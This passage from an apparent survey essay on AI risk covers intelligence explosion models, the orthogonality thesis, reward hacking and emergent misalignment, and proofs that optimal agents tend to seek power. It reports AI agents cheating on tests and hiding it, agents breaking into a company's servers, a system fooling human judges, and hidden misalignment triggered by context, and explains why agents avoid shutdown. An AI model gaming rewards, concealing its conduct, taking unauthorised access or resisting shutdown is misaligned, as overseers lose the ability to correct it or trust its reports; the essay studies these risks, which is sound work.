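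Each doubling of S then requires 2^(1/r) times as much research as the last. But each doubling also makes the AI work twice as fast, so the next one takes 2^(1/r) ÷ 2, or 2^(1/r − 1), times as long as the one before.

With r = 1.25, each doubling needs 1.74 times as much research as the last, but the AI doing the research works twice as fast, so the doubling takes 13% less time. If the first doubling takes 6 months, the second takes 5.2 and the third 4.5. The infinite series adds up to about 46 months, so software would become infinitely good in under four years if the model always held. With r = 0.8, each doubling needs 2.38 times as much research as the last and takes 19% longer. Software still improves without limit, but ever more slowly.

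| Return on research (r) | First doubling | Second doubling | Eleventh doubling | Time to improve about a thousandfold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.25 | 6 months | 5.2 months | 1.5 months | 35 months |
| 1 | 6 months | 6 months | 6 months | 5 years |
| 0.8 | 6 months | 7.1 months | 34 months | More than 12 years |

A value of r below 1 therefore rules out an intelligence explosion but not superintelligence. People could then have twelve years to prepare instead of three.

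The model keeps r constant, although r must eventually fall below 1 as software approaches physical limits. It assumes that AI does all the research from the first day, whereas people still do much of it, and it leaves out data, experiments and the time needed to train a model. It also holds the number of chips fixed, although companies spend the money they earn from better AI on more chips, which would speed up progress.

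It also treats a better researcher as equivalent to a larger number of worse ones. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, objects that, by this logic, some number of first-year computer science students would do better research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models. He separates capability, the share of research tasks that AI can do, from efficiency, the amount of research that each chip produces on those tasks. Each has its own version of r, and an explosion requires both to exceed 1. If only efficiency improves, AI finishes its tasks almost instantly, but research can go no faster than people finish theirs. If only capability improves, a company has to spread the same chips over more and more tasks.

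Tadepalli estimates from recent AI progress that the return is 3.45 for capability and 1.07 for efficiency, though both could plausibly be about 0.5. When he ran the model many times with inputs drawn at random from their plausible ranges, an explosion occurred in 49% of the runs. This figure mostly reflects uncertainty about how fast efficiency improves, for which published estimates differ about tenfold. An explosion occurred in none of the fifth of runs with the slowest efficiency progress, but in 85% of the fifth with the fastest. Tadepalli deliberately leaves out the computing power needed for experiments and training, so the 49% is not a forecast.

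### Why growth is unlikely to go to infinity

In the simple model, software improves continuously. Real AI improves in steps, because a company has to design and train a new model before that model can contribute to research. Ord calls the time each step takes the "generation time". He proves that growth can pass every finite level before some fixed date (a vertical asymptote) only if the generation time shrinks towards zero.

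The time each trip takes also has to shrink fast enough for infinitely many trips to fit into a finite period. If the first trip takes a year and each later one takes half as long as the one before, infinitely many fit into two years. If the trips take a year, half a year, a third of a year, a quarter and so on, their lengths also shrink towards zero, but the total time grows without limit, so only finitely many fit before any given date. If every trip takes three months, only four fit into a year, and the total improvement that year is finite, however large each finite improvement is.

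Growth can reach an asymptote even if each improvement is smaller than the last, as long as the improvements add up to an unlimited total. Ord shows that a quantity could grow by 10% one month, 20% the next, 30% the month after and so on for ever without reaching an asymptote, although this pattern is commonly read as a sign that one is approaching.

Ord thinks it highly unlikely that generation times can get arbitrarily close to zero. He finds it more plausible that progress would accelerate while AI shortened each generation, then settle into a very fast but steady exponential once generations could get no shorter, and finally level off. It might level off well below the limits of intelligence, for example because the chips or the training data were not good enough.

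This makes infinite growth unlikely but removes little of the danger. Ord notes that if AI made research ten times faster and progress never accelerated again, each year would still bring a decade's worth of advances.

### The September 2026 paper

*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) makes the most prominent recent case for taking that possibility seriously. The paper has more than 20 authors, including Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark. They wrote in a personal capacity, according to *The window for action may close* (Stan, 2026). The paper concentrates on software because a company can start using a better model almost immediately, whereas better chips usually take years to design and manufacture.

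Chan and colleagues estimate how many AI researchers OpenAI could run at once. The company has enough computing power to generate about 10^13 tokens (short pieces of text) a day. In one set of tests, models produced about 500,000 tokens on a task that would take a human researcher a working day. At that rate, OpenAI could run the equivalent of 20 million researchers, compared with the thousands that the leading companies employ. Chan and colleagues allow for a tenfold error in either direction. The estimate assumes that expert-level AI would need no more computing power than today's models, and that none of OpenAI's computing power goes to customers. Even so, a few million expert-level copies might together count as a superintelligence, even without an intelligence explosion.

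The paper then examines whether this workforce could overcome diminishing returns. It uses Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill's estimates of r for three areas of AI research, which range from 1.2 to 1.9. If r stayed at such levels after AI had taken over all the research, and nothing else slowed progress, the pace of progress would rise tenfold in about a year and a half. A year's worth of progress at today's pace would then take about five weeks.

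One input to this calculation seems generous, implying that doubling the number of researchers makes progress 2.6 times as fast. In the models that Tadepalli and Ord use, doing so can at most double the speed of progress, because researchers duplicate each other's work. But correcting this while keeping r the same only lengthens the wait from about 17 months to about 23. The uncertainty about r matters much more. In two of the three areas, its plausible range extends below 1, to 0.73 and 0.38, and progress would slow down if r were below 1. The estimates also come from years in which computing power grew rapidly, so some of the gains attributed to researchers may have come from having more chips. But they mostly leave out improvements that companies make to a model after its initial training, so r could be higher than estimated.

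Training time is another obstacle, because large training runs can take three months or more. In the r = 1.25 example, the sixth doubling, which begins about two years in, would take only three months. From then on, either each new model would have to be more than twice as good as the last, or training would have to get shorter. Chan and colleagues suggest that companies could keep improving the same model instead of training a new one, but they admit nobody knows how far this can go.

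News reports sometimes made the paper sound more certain than it is. Olson (2026), in *AI pioneers warn of an "intelligence explosion"*, first writes that the authors say self-improving models "will" create an explosion, and later that they consider one far from certain. The later statement is accurate. They argue that an explosion is plausible enough, and the stakes high enough, for governments to demand information from the companies and develop ways to slow the process down.

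### How much AI research AI already does

*When AI Builds AI*, from the Georgetown University research centre CSET, describes two views of AI's present role in AI research. Some observers see it as the beginning of Good's feedback loop, and others as another useful tool, like the spreadsheets that replaced paper.

According to Chan and colleagues, Anthropic reports that AI's share of its approved code rose from low single digits in January 2025 to over 80% in May 2026, and that the share of its research and development that AI completed with only high-level human supervision rose from 1% in March 2026 to 26% in August. OpenAI wants to have a "true automated AI researcher" in less than two years, according to Insurance Journal's *OpenAI Top Scientist Urges 'Extreme Caution' With Pace of AI*.

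These figures show the share of the work AI does, which is a poor guide to how much faster the work goes. If people still had to do a tenth of every project, and that tenth took as long as before, the project could go at most ten times faster even if AI did the rest instantly. The reported gains in speed are much smaller than the gains in code output. In a survey by METR, a non-profit that measures AI capabilities, technical workers put their own productivity gain at 1.4 to 2 times. Anthropic has reported a gain of about four times for one of its models, also based on staff estimates. Cunningham and colleagues find such numbers hard to interpret, although the upward trend is clear.

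Cunningham and colleagues try to measure the loop directly by multiplying three quantities: how much algorithms improve when research effort grows, how much research effort grows when AI becomes more capable, and how much more capable AI becomes when algorithms improve. If the product exceeds 1, progress can keep accelerating without more people or chips. They set the effect of research effort on algorithms at 1, because both have roughly tripled each year. They put the effect of algorithms on capability at 6.5, measured on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many tests. Each extra point on the index must therefore raise research productivity by more than 1/6.5, or about 15%, for the product to exceed 1. From engineers' reports of how much AI helps them, they estimate that the increase has been about 9% per point since coding agents appeared, which would give the loop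 about three-fifths of the strength it needs.

This is the best available reason to think that an explosion has not begun, but it depends on uncertain estimates. Cunningham and colleagues assume that algorithms become three times as efficient each year, but they cite one estimate of ten times. Using that estimate, with everything else unchanged, the threshold falls to about 7%, and the loop would already be self-sustaining. Faster growth in research effort would raise the threshold. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing power devoted to AI coding had grown 100-fold in six months. If total effort is growing much faster than threefold a year, each unit of effort is achieving less than they assumed, and the threshold should be higher than 15%. In a research note for METR (2026), two of the paper's authors called the calibration "very loose" and said that they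 could not rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

Chan and colleagues accept that the loop has not yet reached the threshold, citing the same paper, but they expect it to. They point to METR's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that a model completes half the time. It used to double about every seven months but has doubled about every three months since 2024. If this continues, by the middle of 2028 AI will complete projects that take people months. But the tasks are mostly routine computer work, and Ord warns that a model could have an infinite time horizon on such tasks and still lack creativity or the ability to learn on the job.

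Tests on research tasks give mixed results. Models generally beat people given 8 to 40 hours on optimisation problems, where the goal is to improve a number such as a program's speed. They do badly at complex debugging, and OpenAI's GPT-6 still fails some debugging tasks that experienced researchers can complete in hours or days. Such uneven abilities could produce what Cunningham and colleagues call a "growth spurt". If two processes each use half of a company's computing power and AI can improve only one of them, overall efficiency can at most double, even if that process comes to need no computing power.

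### Whether chips would hold the loop back

Even millions of AI researchers would need chips to test their ideas. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that OpenAI used 90% of its research computing power in 2024 for experiments and only 10% for the final training of models. If experiments already limit progress, adding researchers would mainly lengthen the wait for chips.

The usual reply is that experiments need less compute as algorithms improve. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* notes that past algorithmic improvements made both experiments and training runs more efficient, and suggests that these gains could let progress keep accelerating.

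Whether the reply works depends on how large the experiments have to be. Suppose a discovery halves the computing power needed to train any model. A company can now run twice as many experiments of the old size. But it can also train a model that would previously have required twice as many chips as it has. If only experiments near that new scale can tell it what works there, each one uses as much computing power as before, and the company can't run any more of them. Chan and colleagues conclude from the limited evidence that an explosion driven by software alone is impossible if experiments have to grow in proportion to the largest training runs. Nobody knows whether they do, but researchers can already predict some results for large models from very small ones, and AI might get better at this. Whitfill and another economist, Cheryl Wu, tried to measure how far research labour can replace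 computing power, but their results were inconclusive.

A shortage of chips would not end the feedback either. Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* describes two loops besides the software one, in which AI helps to design chips or earns the money to buy them. Those loops depend on factories and construction, so they would be slower and give people more time to notice what was happening.

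### Whether present methods can reach superintelligence

Field, Douglas and Krueger interviewed 25 AI researchers for *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) and found academics more sceptical of explosive growth than staff at the leading AI companies. Company staff see results that outsiders don't, but they also have more reason to believe that their work will change the world.

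El Louadi (2025) makes the sceptical case in *Humanity in the Age of AI*, arguing that sixty years after Good proposed the idea, nobody had observed an AI system that kept improving itself. In experiments, systems made modest gains for a cycle or two and then levelled off. People, rather than AI systems, conceived every major advance in AI design between 2023 and 2025. El Louadi adds that research spending rose from $52 billion a year to a projected $250 billion while the yearly gain on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam for AI, fell from 16.1 points to 3.6.

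The exam results are weak evidence of a slowdown, because scores cannot exceed 100%. A student who goes from 50% to 90% in one year and to 95% in the next is still learning. The claim about sustained self-improvement has held up better, since Cunningham and colleagues still put the self-improvement loop below the threshold in September 2026. But sixty years without an intelligence explosion are little evidence about what happens once AI can do research, because AI could not do research for nearly all of that time.

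Results from 2026 also weaken El Louadi's claim that people control every stage of research. Chan and colleagues describe AI systems that independently found better solutions to an AI safety problem than human experts had. Another system generated ideas, ran the experiments and wrote a paper that passed peer review, though only for a conference workshop, where standards can be lower. None of these systems invented a new kind of AI, so a sceptic can still hold that the most important ideas will have to come from people.

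A better argument for scepticism is that the way recent models learn works better in some fields than others. Much of their progress in mathematics and programming comes from attempting problems that a computer can mark automatically. Companies will depend more heavily on this method because, according to a forecast that Chan and colleagues cite, internet text is growing too slowly to sustain even the present rate of progress beyond 2028. The method works well for AI research, where a program can often measure whether a change helped. It works less well in biology, where an experiment may take weeks, or in politics, where people may never agree on whether a decision was right. Ord doubts that present methods would succeed without a clear way to score answers, even with unlimited computing power. Cunningham and colleagues similarly allow that AI might rapidly get better at improving algorithms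 while its broader abilities lag behind.

If that is right, the loop could run fast and still produce systems too narrow to count as superintelligent. The sceptics would then be right about superintelligence, but this would be only partly reassuring, because Carlsmith's argument doesn't depend on it. AI could also still become very good at hacking, since a computer can usually check whether a break-in has succeeded.

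## Would its goals conflict with human interests?

Bostrom (2012) argues in *The Superintelligent Will* that greater intelligence would not necessarily make a system more moral. His orthogonality thesis holds that a system of almost any intelligence could, in principle, have "more or less any final goal". A final goal is one an agent pursues for its own sake, unlike an instrumental goal, which is a step towards something else. Bostrom uses "intelligence" to mean skill at prediction, planning and finding ways to achieve an end. A system could use a great deal of this skill to cure diseases, or to count the grains of sand on the island of Boracay.

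He allows a few exceptions. A very simple system may lack the memory for a complicated goal, and an intelligent system whose urgent goal was to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long.

Some goals seem irrational however cleverly an agent pursues them. Derek Parfit imagined a man who cares about all his future pains except those on Tuesdays. He would choose agony next Tuesday over a slight ache on any other day. Bostrom doesn't object to calling this man irrational. The man could still be very good at moving his suffering to Tuesdays, and that kind of skill is what matters for predicting what an AI system would do.

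### What the thesis leaves open

The orthogonality thesis is about which minds are possible, not how likely anyone is to build a dangerous one. A keyboard can produce almost any string of characters, but most of what people type is readable because they are trying to write something. AI companies don't choose goals at random either. *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that people defend the modest claim about possibility but then rely on a much stronger one, and so overstate the chance of hostile AI. Someone makes this mistake if they infer that a superintelligence will probably have a bad goal because most possible goals are bad for humanity, without also showing that training resembles a random draw.

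The thesis doesn't imply that good goals are likely either. Bostrom notes that giving a superintelligence a chosen goal might be hard even for people who knew how to build one, and he expects a simple goal such as counting sand to be easier to build in than human values. In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Tarsney (2025) explains that, under the thesis, training a system to be good at reaching its ends doesn't guarantee that it cares about human welfare. He adds that the wider argument also depends on alignment being difficult, or at least hard to confirm before release. Tarsney defends part of that argument but finds it unclear whether alignment will be hard.

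### Two senses of "intelligence"

Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, object that the standard argument uses "intelligence" in two senses. The claim that a superintelligence would escape human control is about general intelligence, a greater degree of the broad understanding that people have. The orthogonality thesis is about instrumental intelligence, which is skill at finding means to a given end. They accept each claim in its own sense but deny that the two combine into a valid argument.

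Müller and Cannon don't think that using one sense of "intelligence" throughout would rescue the argument. A chess program has superhuman instrumental skill, but only within the game, so it threatens nobody. To become dangerous, it would have to step back from the game and realise, for example, that it can't win if someone turns it off. But people who can step back in this way can also question the game itself. An adult playing chess with a small child may decide that the point is for both to enjoy it, and let the child win. Müller and Cannon imagine a vastly improved Go program that thinks of robbing a bank to bribe its opponent, and of killing all humans to improve its chances, but never thinks that some things matter more than winning at Go. They find it arbitrary to suppose that the program could have the first two thoughts but not the third.

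In *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, Häggström (2021) replies that the program could have all three thoughts and still keep its goal. Suppose an AI that wants only to make paperclips considers whether it should preserve ecosystems instead. It needs a standard for comparing the two goals, and the only one it has is the number of paperclips. Switching would normally mean fewer paperclips, so it doesn't switch. Häggström allows for rare exceptions. A stronger AI might threaten to destroy every paperclip unless the first one took up ecosystem preservation, and promise 10^17 paperclips if it did. The first AI would then change its goal because doing so would lead to more paperclips.

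He adds that intelligence includes the ability to reject false ideas. A superintelligence could consider the idea that the moon is made of green cheese without believing it. In the same way, the Go program could consider whether killing everyone is bad and conclude that it isn't, because for this program "bad" means winning fewer games.

Häggström admits that this reply is weaker if some moral truth binds every agent. That would require that objective moral truths exist, that any sufficiently intelligent agent could discover them, and that discovering them would compel it to act accordingly. He is sceptical that all three hold but doesn't rule it out. Even if they do, humanity might not survive, because the true morality might favour replacing people with something happier.

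In *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?*, Dung doubts that the third condition offers as much protection as it seems to. The condition usually rests on moral internalism, the view that anyone who sincerely judges that they ought to do something has a reason or some motivation to do it. In a 2020 survey that Dung cites, 41% of specialists in the foundations of ethics leaned towards this view, and 65% towards the existence of objective moral truths. Even if both views are correct, an internalist can accept that a superintelligence might write excellent ethics papers and then turn everyone into paperclips. They would deny that the machine's statements about right and wrong were sincere moral judgements, as many internalists already do for a psychopath who lectures well on ethics, but this would not make the machine any safer.

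These replies show that a superintelligence could keep a bad goal, which is enough to defend the orthogonality thesis, but not that it would start with one. They also assume that the system has a definite final goal to protect, and Häggström concedes that relying on this is somewhat circular. People often don't know their final goals, and they revise their ambitions over a lifetime. A system that learned from human writing might do the same.

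Even if Müller and Cannon are right about fully general intelligence, Carlsmith's argument could still hold, because the agents it describes can be worse than people at many things, including moral reflection. Müller and Cannon accept that highly capable instrumental AI could do very significant damage if people designed or used it badly.

A more promising objection, suggested by the philosopher Peter Railton, is that systems may learn sensitivity to moral considerations and to other features of the world together, so that a system without the first would be worse at many other things. Dung answers that this would at most give a superintelligence moral skill, which it might not care to use. Refuting the orthogonality thesis would require showing that a system can't acquire certain abilities without acquiring certain goals. Current training methods are evidence against this, because developers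 can train a system to maximise almost any reward, including the score in a video game. Dung leaves open whether training on such varied rewards could also produce the wide range of abilities that a superintelligence would need.

### How training can instil the wrong goal

Developers generally train a modern AI system by rewarding some of its behaviour, rather than writing goals into it line by line. A training algorithm adjusts the system so that it earns more reward.

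Trainers sometimes reward an AI system for the wrong thing, which researchers call reward misspecification. In *Language Agents Reduce the Risk of Existential Catastrophe*, Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini retell a case that Dario Amodei and Jack Clark described in 2016. A system was learning to play CoastRunners, a boat-racing game. Its trainers wanted it to race around the track, but they rewarded it with the game's score, which came from hitting targets along the way. The system found a small lagoon where it could circle and hit the same targets over and over.

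Suppose, using invented numbers, that each target is worth 10 points and a full race passes 30 of them, for a total of 300. A loop around the lagoon hits three targets and earns 30 points. After ten loops the boat has as many points as a full race would earn, and each further loop adds more. The system did well at the task as the reward defined it, but the reward didn't match what its trainers wanted.

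Using human judges instead of a score only partly solves this, because the system then learns whatever earns their approval. One system that was supposed to grasp a ball learned to hold its arm between the ball and the camera, which fooled the people judging it.

A system can also learn the wrong goal from a correct reward, if that goal leads to the same behaviour as the right one throughout training. This is called goal misgeneralisation. In a 2022 experiment by Langosco and colleagues, an agent learned to open chests with keys in an environment with many chests and few keys. With ten chests and two keys, for example, an agent whose only goal is to open chests would pick up both keys and open two chests. An agent that also has the goal of collecting keys would do the same and earn the same reward, so training can't distinguish between them. With two chests and ten keys, the first agent would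 stop after two keys, while the second would keep collecting keys it can't use. When the researchers moved their agent to an environment with many keys and few chests, it behaved like the second agent.

More varied training can help, but not always. In another of their experiments, an agent that was supposed to find cheese in a maze instead learned to head for the upper right corner, where the cheese usually was. The problem remained even when the researchers sometimes put the cheese elsewhere during training. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini point out that the key collector had come to value a means as an end, and worry that an agent might come to value power in the same way.

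### How bad the goals would have to be

These cases make some degree of misalignment plausible. Thorstad agrees, noting that even a system that cared slightly too much about people drinking green tea would count as misaligned. But he says no one has shown that misalignment will become severe enough for a system to accept humanity's permanent disempowerment in order to reach its goals.

He describes two ways it might become that bad. In "catastrophic underweighting", a system gives far too little weight to some kinds of human disempowerment. In "rapid swamping", it values something else so much that achievable amounts of it outweigh the loss. Suppose a system counts the end of human control as minus one million and each hospital it builds as plus one. It would seize power to build two million hospitals, but not to build a thousand. A goal that looks harmless on a small scale could therefore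 be disastrous in a system able to pursue it on a very large one.

Thorstad thinks the standard examples give little reason to expect either. They mostly involve simple systems with crude rewards, whereas a language model has learned from text on nearly every area of human knowledge. In a story of Stuart Russell's, an AI system told to cure cancer as quickly as possible gives everyone tumours so that it can test more drugs. Thorstad told GPT-4o, an OpenAI model that he called far from the best available, to suppose that it was a superintelligent computer with this sole aim, and asked whether it would consider infecting everyone. Its answer was no, because its goal would be to save lives and reduce suffering.

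This is a good answer to Russell's story if the danger is that a machine will take its instructions too literally, but it is weak evidence about what a powerful system would do. Thorstad asked a question with an obvious right answer and gave the model no opportunity to infect anybody. He also accepts that a system that wanted to disempower humanity would have reason to hide it, and such a system would have given the same reply.

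Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, gives another reason why small errors might not matter. People's values differ, but few would call it a catastrophe if someone else's values shaped the distant future. An AI system whose values fell within the human range might be no worse. An argument for catastrophe therefore has to show that alignment will be imperfect and that the errors will be large enough to be catastrophic, and nobody knows how large that is.

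Eliezer Yudkowsky has argued that human value is fragile. If an AI system's goals left out people's dislike of boredom, for instance, its ideal future might be a single wonderful moment repeated forever. Grace replies that human faces are fragile in the same sense, because a face without a nose looks badly wrong, but image generators that have learned from many real faces hardly ever leave out the nose. Leaving out the nose is the kind of mistake a child makes when drawing from memory, and Grace suspects that the dislike of boredom would go missing only if a person tried to list all human values.

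The comparison with faces is helpful but incomplete, because anyone can check a face by looking at it, whereas some errors in values would appear only in situations nobody had tested. A system might also understand that it was in training and act as though it had the values its developers wanted. Grace acknowledges that the values of a system like this could be arbitrarily far from human ones, and her optimism depends on developers not creating such a system by accident.

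### Whether language agents are safer

Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini think that a newer way of building agents removes much of the danger. A language agent combines a large language model with a program that stores the agent's goals, beliefs and plans as ordinary sentences. In a 2023 experiment by Park and colleagues, language agents lived in a simulated town called Smallville. One of them, Sam Moore, woke up with the goal of running in a local election and spent the day trying to persuade his neighbours to vote for him. Researchers could read every resident's plans.

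Such an agent doesn't need a points system to learn what a race is. Its user can write "try to win the race", and the model's common sense rules out circling in a lagoon. If it knows that keys are useful only for opening chests, it has no reason to hoard them. Users can also add constraints, such as "don't harm people", read the agent's plans, and stop any that are dangerous.

Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini apply this to Carlsmith's last four premises, which together give a probability of about 10% once powerful AI exists. They think language agents make alignment difficulty and disempowerment "very substantially" less likely, and power-seeking moderately less likely. They take these phrases to mean cuts of 50% and 25% in their cautious version, and 90% and 50% in their bolder one.

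| Premise | Carlsmith | Cautious version | Bolder version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment difficulty | 40% | 20% | 4% |
| Power-seeking | 65% | 49% | 32.5% |
| Disempowerment | 40% | 20% | 4% |
| Catastrophe | 95% | 95% | 95% |
| All four | 9.9% | 1.9% | 0.05% |

The two totals differ almost 40-fold only because the versions use different numbers for "very substantially" and "moderately". The totals show how much would follow if the argument were right, but they are not evidence that it is right.

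The argument also assumes that the goal in the agent's file is the one that guides its behaviour. But a language model does the agent's reasoning, and a sufficiently advanced model might have its own goals, which it could pursue while appearing to plan a Valentine's Day party. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini consider this unlikely. They say the model doesn't know its answers are steering an agent, and that it could store a long-term plan only in the agent's memory, where people could read it.

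That described the agents of 2023 better than it describes today's. Companies now reward language models for solving problems whose answers a computer can check, so a model may pick up goals from its rewards before any user gives it an instruction. Written goals were supposed to avoid this problem. Understanding language also didn't stop OpenAI's agents, which ran on language models, from cheating in July 2026 and trying to hide it.

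Dung's distinction between moral skill and moral motivation applies here too. A model that understands its user is unlikely to misread an instruction, but it can know what people want without wanting it for them. A con artist, for example, uses his understanding of his victim's wishes against the victim. Thorstad's test and the case for language agents give good reason to expect that powerful AI will understand human values, but much less reason to expect that it will act on them when they conflict with something it has learned to pursue. Both still justify some optimism, because developers could hardly teach a system to care about things it didn't understand, and better understanding removes that obstacle to alignment.

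### Experiments with models that learn to cheat

A language model learning to program can sometimes find a way to pass the tests without doing the task. Researchers call this reward hacking. It is a modern case of reward misspecification, because the model is rewarded for passing the tests rather than for doing the task. Cheating on programming tests would be a fairly minor problem by itself, but it could lead to emergent misalignment, in which a model that learns one narrow kind of bad behaviour starts to behave badly in other ways. In November 2025 researchers at Anthropic, including Evan Hubinger, reported that emergent misalignment had arisen from reward hacking in production training, the kind companies use for the models they release.

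*Shallow Beliefs* (2026) compares training runs in which a model learned to reward hack with runs in which it never did. Scores on tests for misalignment rose clearly when the hacking began, and runs without hacking showed no such rise. Some other difference between the runs might have contributed, but the timing suggests that the hacking was at least partly responsible.

The experiment also tested a remedy called inoculation prompting, in which the researchers gave some models instructions during training that presented the hacking as acceptable. These models scored very similarly to models that had never learned to hack. One possible explanation is that a model learns to disregard what people want in general when it cheats against its instructions, but not when it cheats with permission.

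If permission is what matters, convincing a model beforehand that reward hacking is compatible with good behaviour might be enough to prevent emergent misalignment. The researchers tested this by training a model on synthetic documents conveying that idea. The trained model expressed the belief significantly more often than the original, both when asked directly and when the researchers argued against it, and it judged its own hacking more favourably. But the belief did not prevent emergent misalignment. The model's stated beliefs were therefore a poor guide to how training would change its behaviour, which is a further reason not to rely on GPT-4o's answer about tumours.

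These results weaken Thorstad's argument that misgeneralisation will become rarer and narrower as systems learn from a wider range of situations, because models with very broad training still went from cheating on tests to other kinds of misbehaviour. His main point still stands, because scoring worse on a misalignment test is much less extreme than accepting the end of human control. A change to the training instructions could also undo most of the harm, which supports his case.

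How reassuring this is depends on whether the remedy removes the misalignment or hides it. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) warns that common interventions can hide emergent misalignment so that it appears only when something in the context triggers it. Inoculation prompting seems especially prone to this. A model that learned to cheat only when told that cheating was acceptable might pass every ordinary test, then misbehave when a user happened to write something similar. Maxime Riché and a co-author argued in February 2026 that such effects confound the published results on inoculation.

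Researchers can look for hidden misalignment by testing models in situations that resemble their training, but they will find only the triggers they think to try. Nobody can safely run the most important test, which would give a system a real chance to take power from people.

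## Would it seek power?

A system with a harmless-sounding goal could still have a reason to take control away from people. Stuart Russell's example is a machine whose job is to fetch coffee. It can't fetch coffee if it is switched off, so it has a reason to stop anyone from switching it off, even though nobody gave it the goal of surviving. Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, imagined a machine given the task of proving the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture in mathematics. More computing power would help, so the machine might turn the whole planet, including the people on it, into computers.

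Stephen Omohundro, an American computer scientist, argued along these lines in 2008, and Bostrom gave the idea its best-known form in 2012. His thesis of instrumental convergence holds that achieving certain intermediate aims would improve an agent's chances of success "for a wide range of final goals and a wide range of situations". He infers that many intelligent agents will probably pursue those aims. The usual candidates include survival, resources, information, greater intelligence and preserving one's present goals. The last of these is why Häggström's AI would not give up paperclips. An agent has to survive to achieve anything, and it can achieve more with greater resources or better information. Tarsney suggests that most of these aims are forms of power.

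### Useful, pursued, and pursued to the point of catastrophe

Thorstad argues that discussions of instrumental convergence run together three claims that need separate arguments:

- Usefulness: power would help agents reach most goals.
- Pursuit: many agents will pursue power.
- Catastrophic pursuit: many agents will pursue power so far that, if they succeeded, humanity would permanently lose control of its future.

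An agent can find something useful and still refuse to do what it takes to get it. Money would help Thorstad with many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the law. An agent that does pursue money or power may also stop far short of causing a catastrophe. Most people work for a salary, far fewer would hurt others for a fortune, and hardly anyone wants to rule the world.

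Carlsmith's argument depends on AI pursuing power on a catastrophic scale, because it concludes that practically all of humanity would permanently lose power. An agent would also be pursuing power if it quietly reserved more computing time than its task required, or delayed its own replacement by a week. Either might be an expensive nuisance, but people would still be in charge. Such agents could bring about a takeover only if there were enough of them for their small gains to add up.

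The claim of catastrophic pursuit is stronger than the argument requires in one respect, though. If companies released a thousand powerful agents and only one wanted to rule the world, that one might be enough to cause a catastrophe. A claim about a wide range of possible agents matters mainly as a guide to the few that companies will build.

The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face's servers are evidence for pursuit of power, because they took access that nobody had given them. They are much weaker evidence for catastrophic pursuit, since breaking into one company's computers during a test is far less extreme than seeking permanent control of humanity.

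### Which goals favour survival

Some researchers, including Yann LeCun and Melanie Mitchell, suspect that people who expect machines to seek power are attributing human instincts to them. Turner, Smith and colleagues tried to settle the question in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (2019) with a proof that assumes no such instincts. They study agents that move between a finite number of states and collect a reward in each. A reward function, which assigns a number to every state, represents the agent's goal.

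A small example based on Pac-Man shows how the proof works. Suppose the game can end in three ways: a ghost kills Pac-Man at once, or he escapes and eats either a cherry or an apple. There are six ways to give these endings scores of 10, 5 and 0, and each is a different goal.

| Killed by the ghost | Cherry | Apple | Best ending |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 | 0 | Killed |
| 10 | 0 | 5 | Killed |
| 5 | 10 | 0 | Cherry |
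| 0 | 10 | 5 | Cherry |
| 5 | 0 | 10 | Apple |
| 0 | 5 | 10 | Apple |

Avoiding the ghost is best under four of the six goals. If there are n other endings instead of two, and all the scores are different, each of the n + 1 endings scores highest under the same number of goals, so avoiding the ghost is best under n/(n + 1) of them. That is 91% with ten other endings and 99.9% with 999. The same reasoning applies to an agent that can either shut down or carry on and choose among n other final states.

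The calculation treats death like any other ending. The cherry is also the best ending in only a third of the assignments, so most goals favour avoiding the cherry too. The ghost differs because walking into it rules out both fruits, while an agent that walks away can still reach either. An agent that wants the cherry and an agent that wants the apple will therefore both start by walking away from the ghost.

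Turner and colleagues prove a more general version for agents that choose perfectly and care about their average reward over the long run. If such an agent could stay for ever in any of several states, most reward functions give it no reason to end up in any particular one. Such a robot would tend not to stay for ever in the exact centre of a room, although it might well pass through. It can't pass through shutdown, because nothing comes afterwards, so it would tend to avoid shutdown.

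### What "power" and "most" mean in the proof

Turner and colleagues define the power of a state as how well a perfect agent could do from there, on average, across many possible goals. In symbols:

POWER(s) = (1 − γ)/γ × the average of [V\*(s) − R(s)]

Here s is the agent's present state, R(s) is the reward for being there, and V\*(s) is the largest total reward the agent could collect from that point on. The average runs over possible reward functions. The discount rate γ, which lies between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less, so a reward two steps away counts γ² times as much as one now. The formula subtracts R(s) because the agent can't change its present state. The factor (1 − γ)/γ turns the total into a figure per step, so an agent able to collect a reward of 1 at every future step has a power of 1.

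Suppose the reward in each state is a random number between 0 and 1. An agent that has shut down receives the reward for shutdown, which averages 1/2. An agent that can choose between two states to stay in receives the higher of two random numbers, which averages 2/3. With three states, the average is 3/4. In this sense, more options give an agent more power, whatever its goal.

The definition assumes that the agent knows how to use its options. Taken literally, it implies that anyone buying a lottery ticket has the power to win, because some choice of ticket would win. Turner and colleagues therefore sketch a variant that counts only what an agent knows how to do, so an agent can gain power by learning. In their example, an agent could reach five final states but knows the way to only three. If the rewards are random as before, its power is 3/4, and it rises to 5/6 when the agent learns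 the way to the other two.

Perfect agents do not always take the option that gives them more power. Suppose an agent wants to settle in the best of three towns. One road leads to all three, and a more direct road leads to only two of them. The agent has more power on the first road, 3/4 against 2/3, but it has a reason to take that road only if the best town is the one the direct road doesn't reach. This is true for a third of goals. For the other two-thirds, the direct road gets the agent to the best town sooner.

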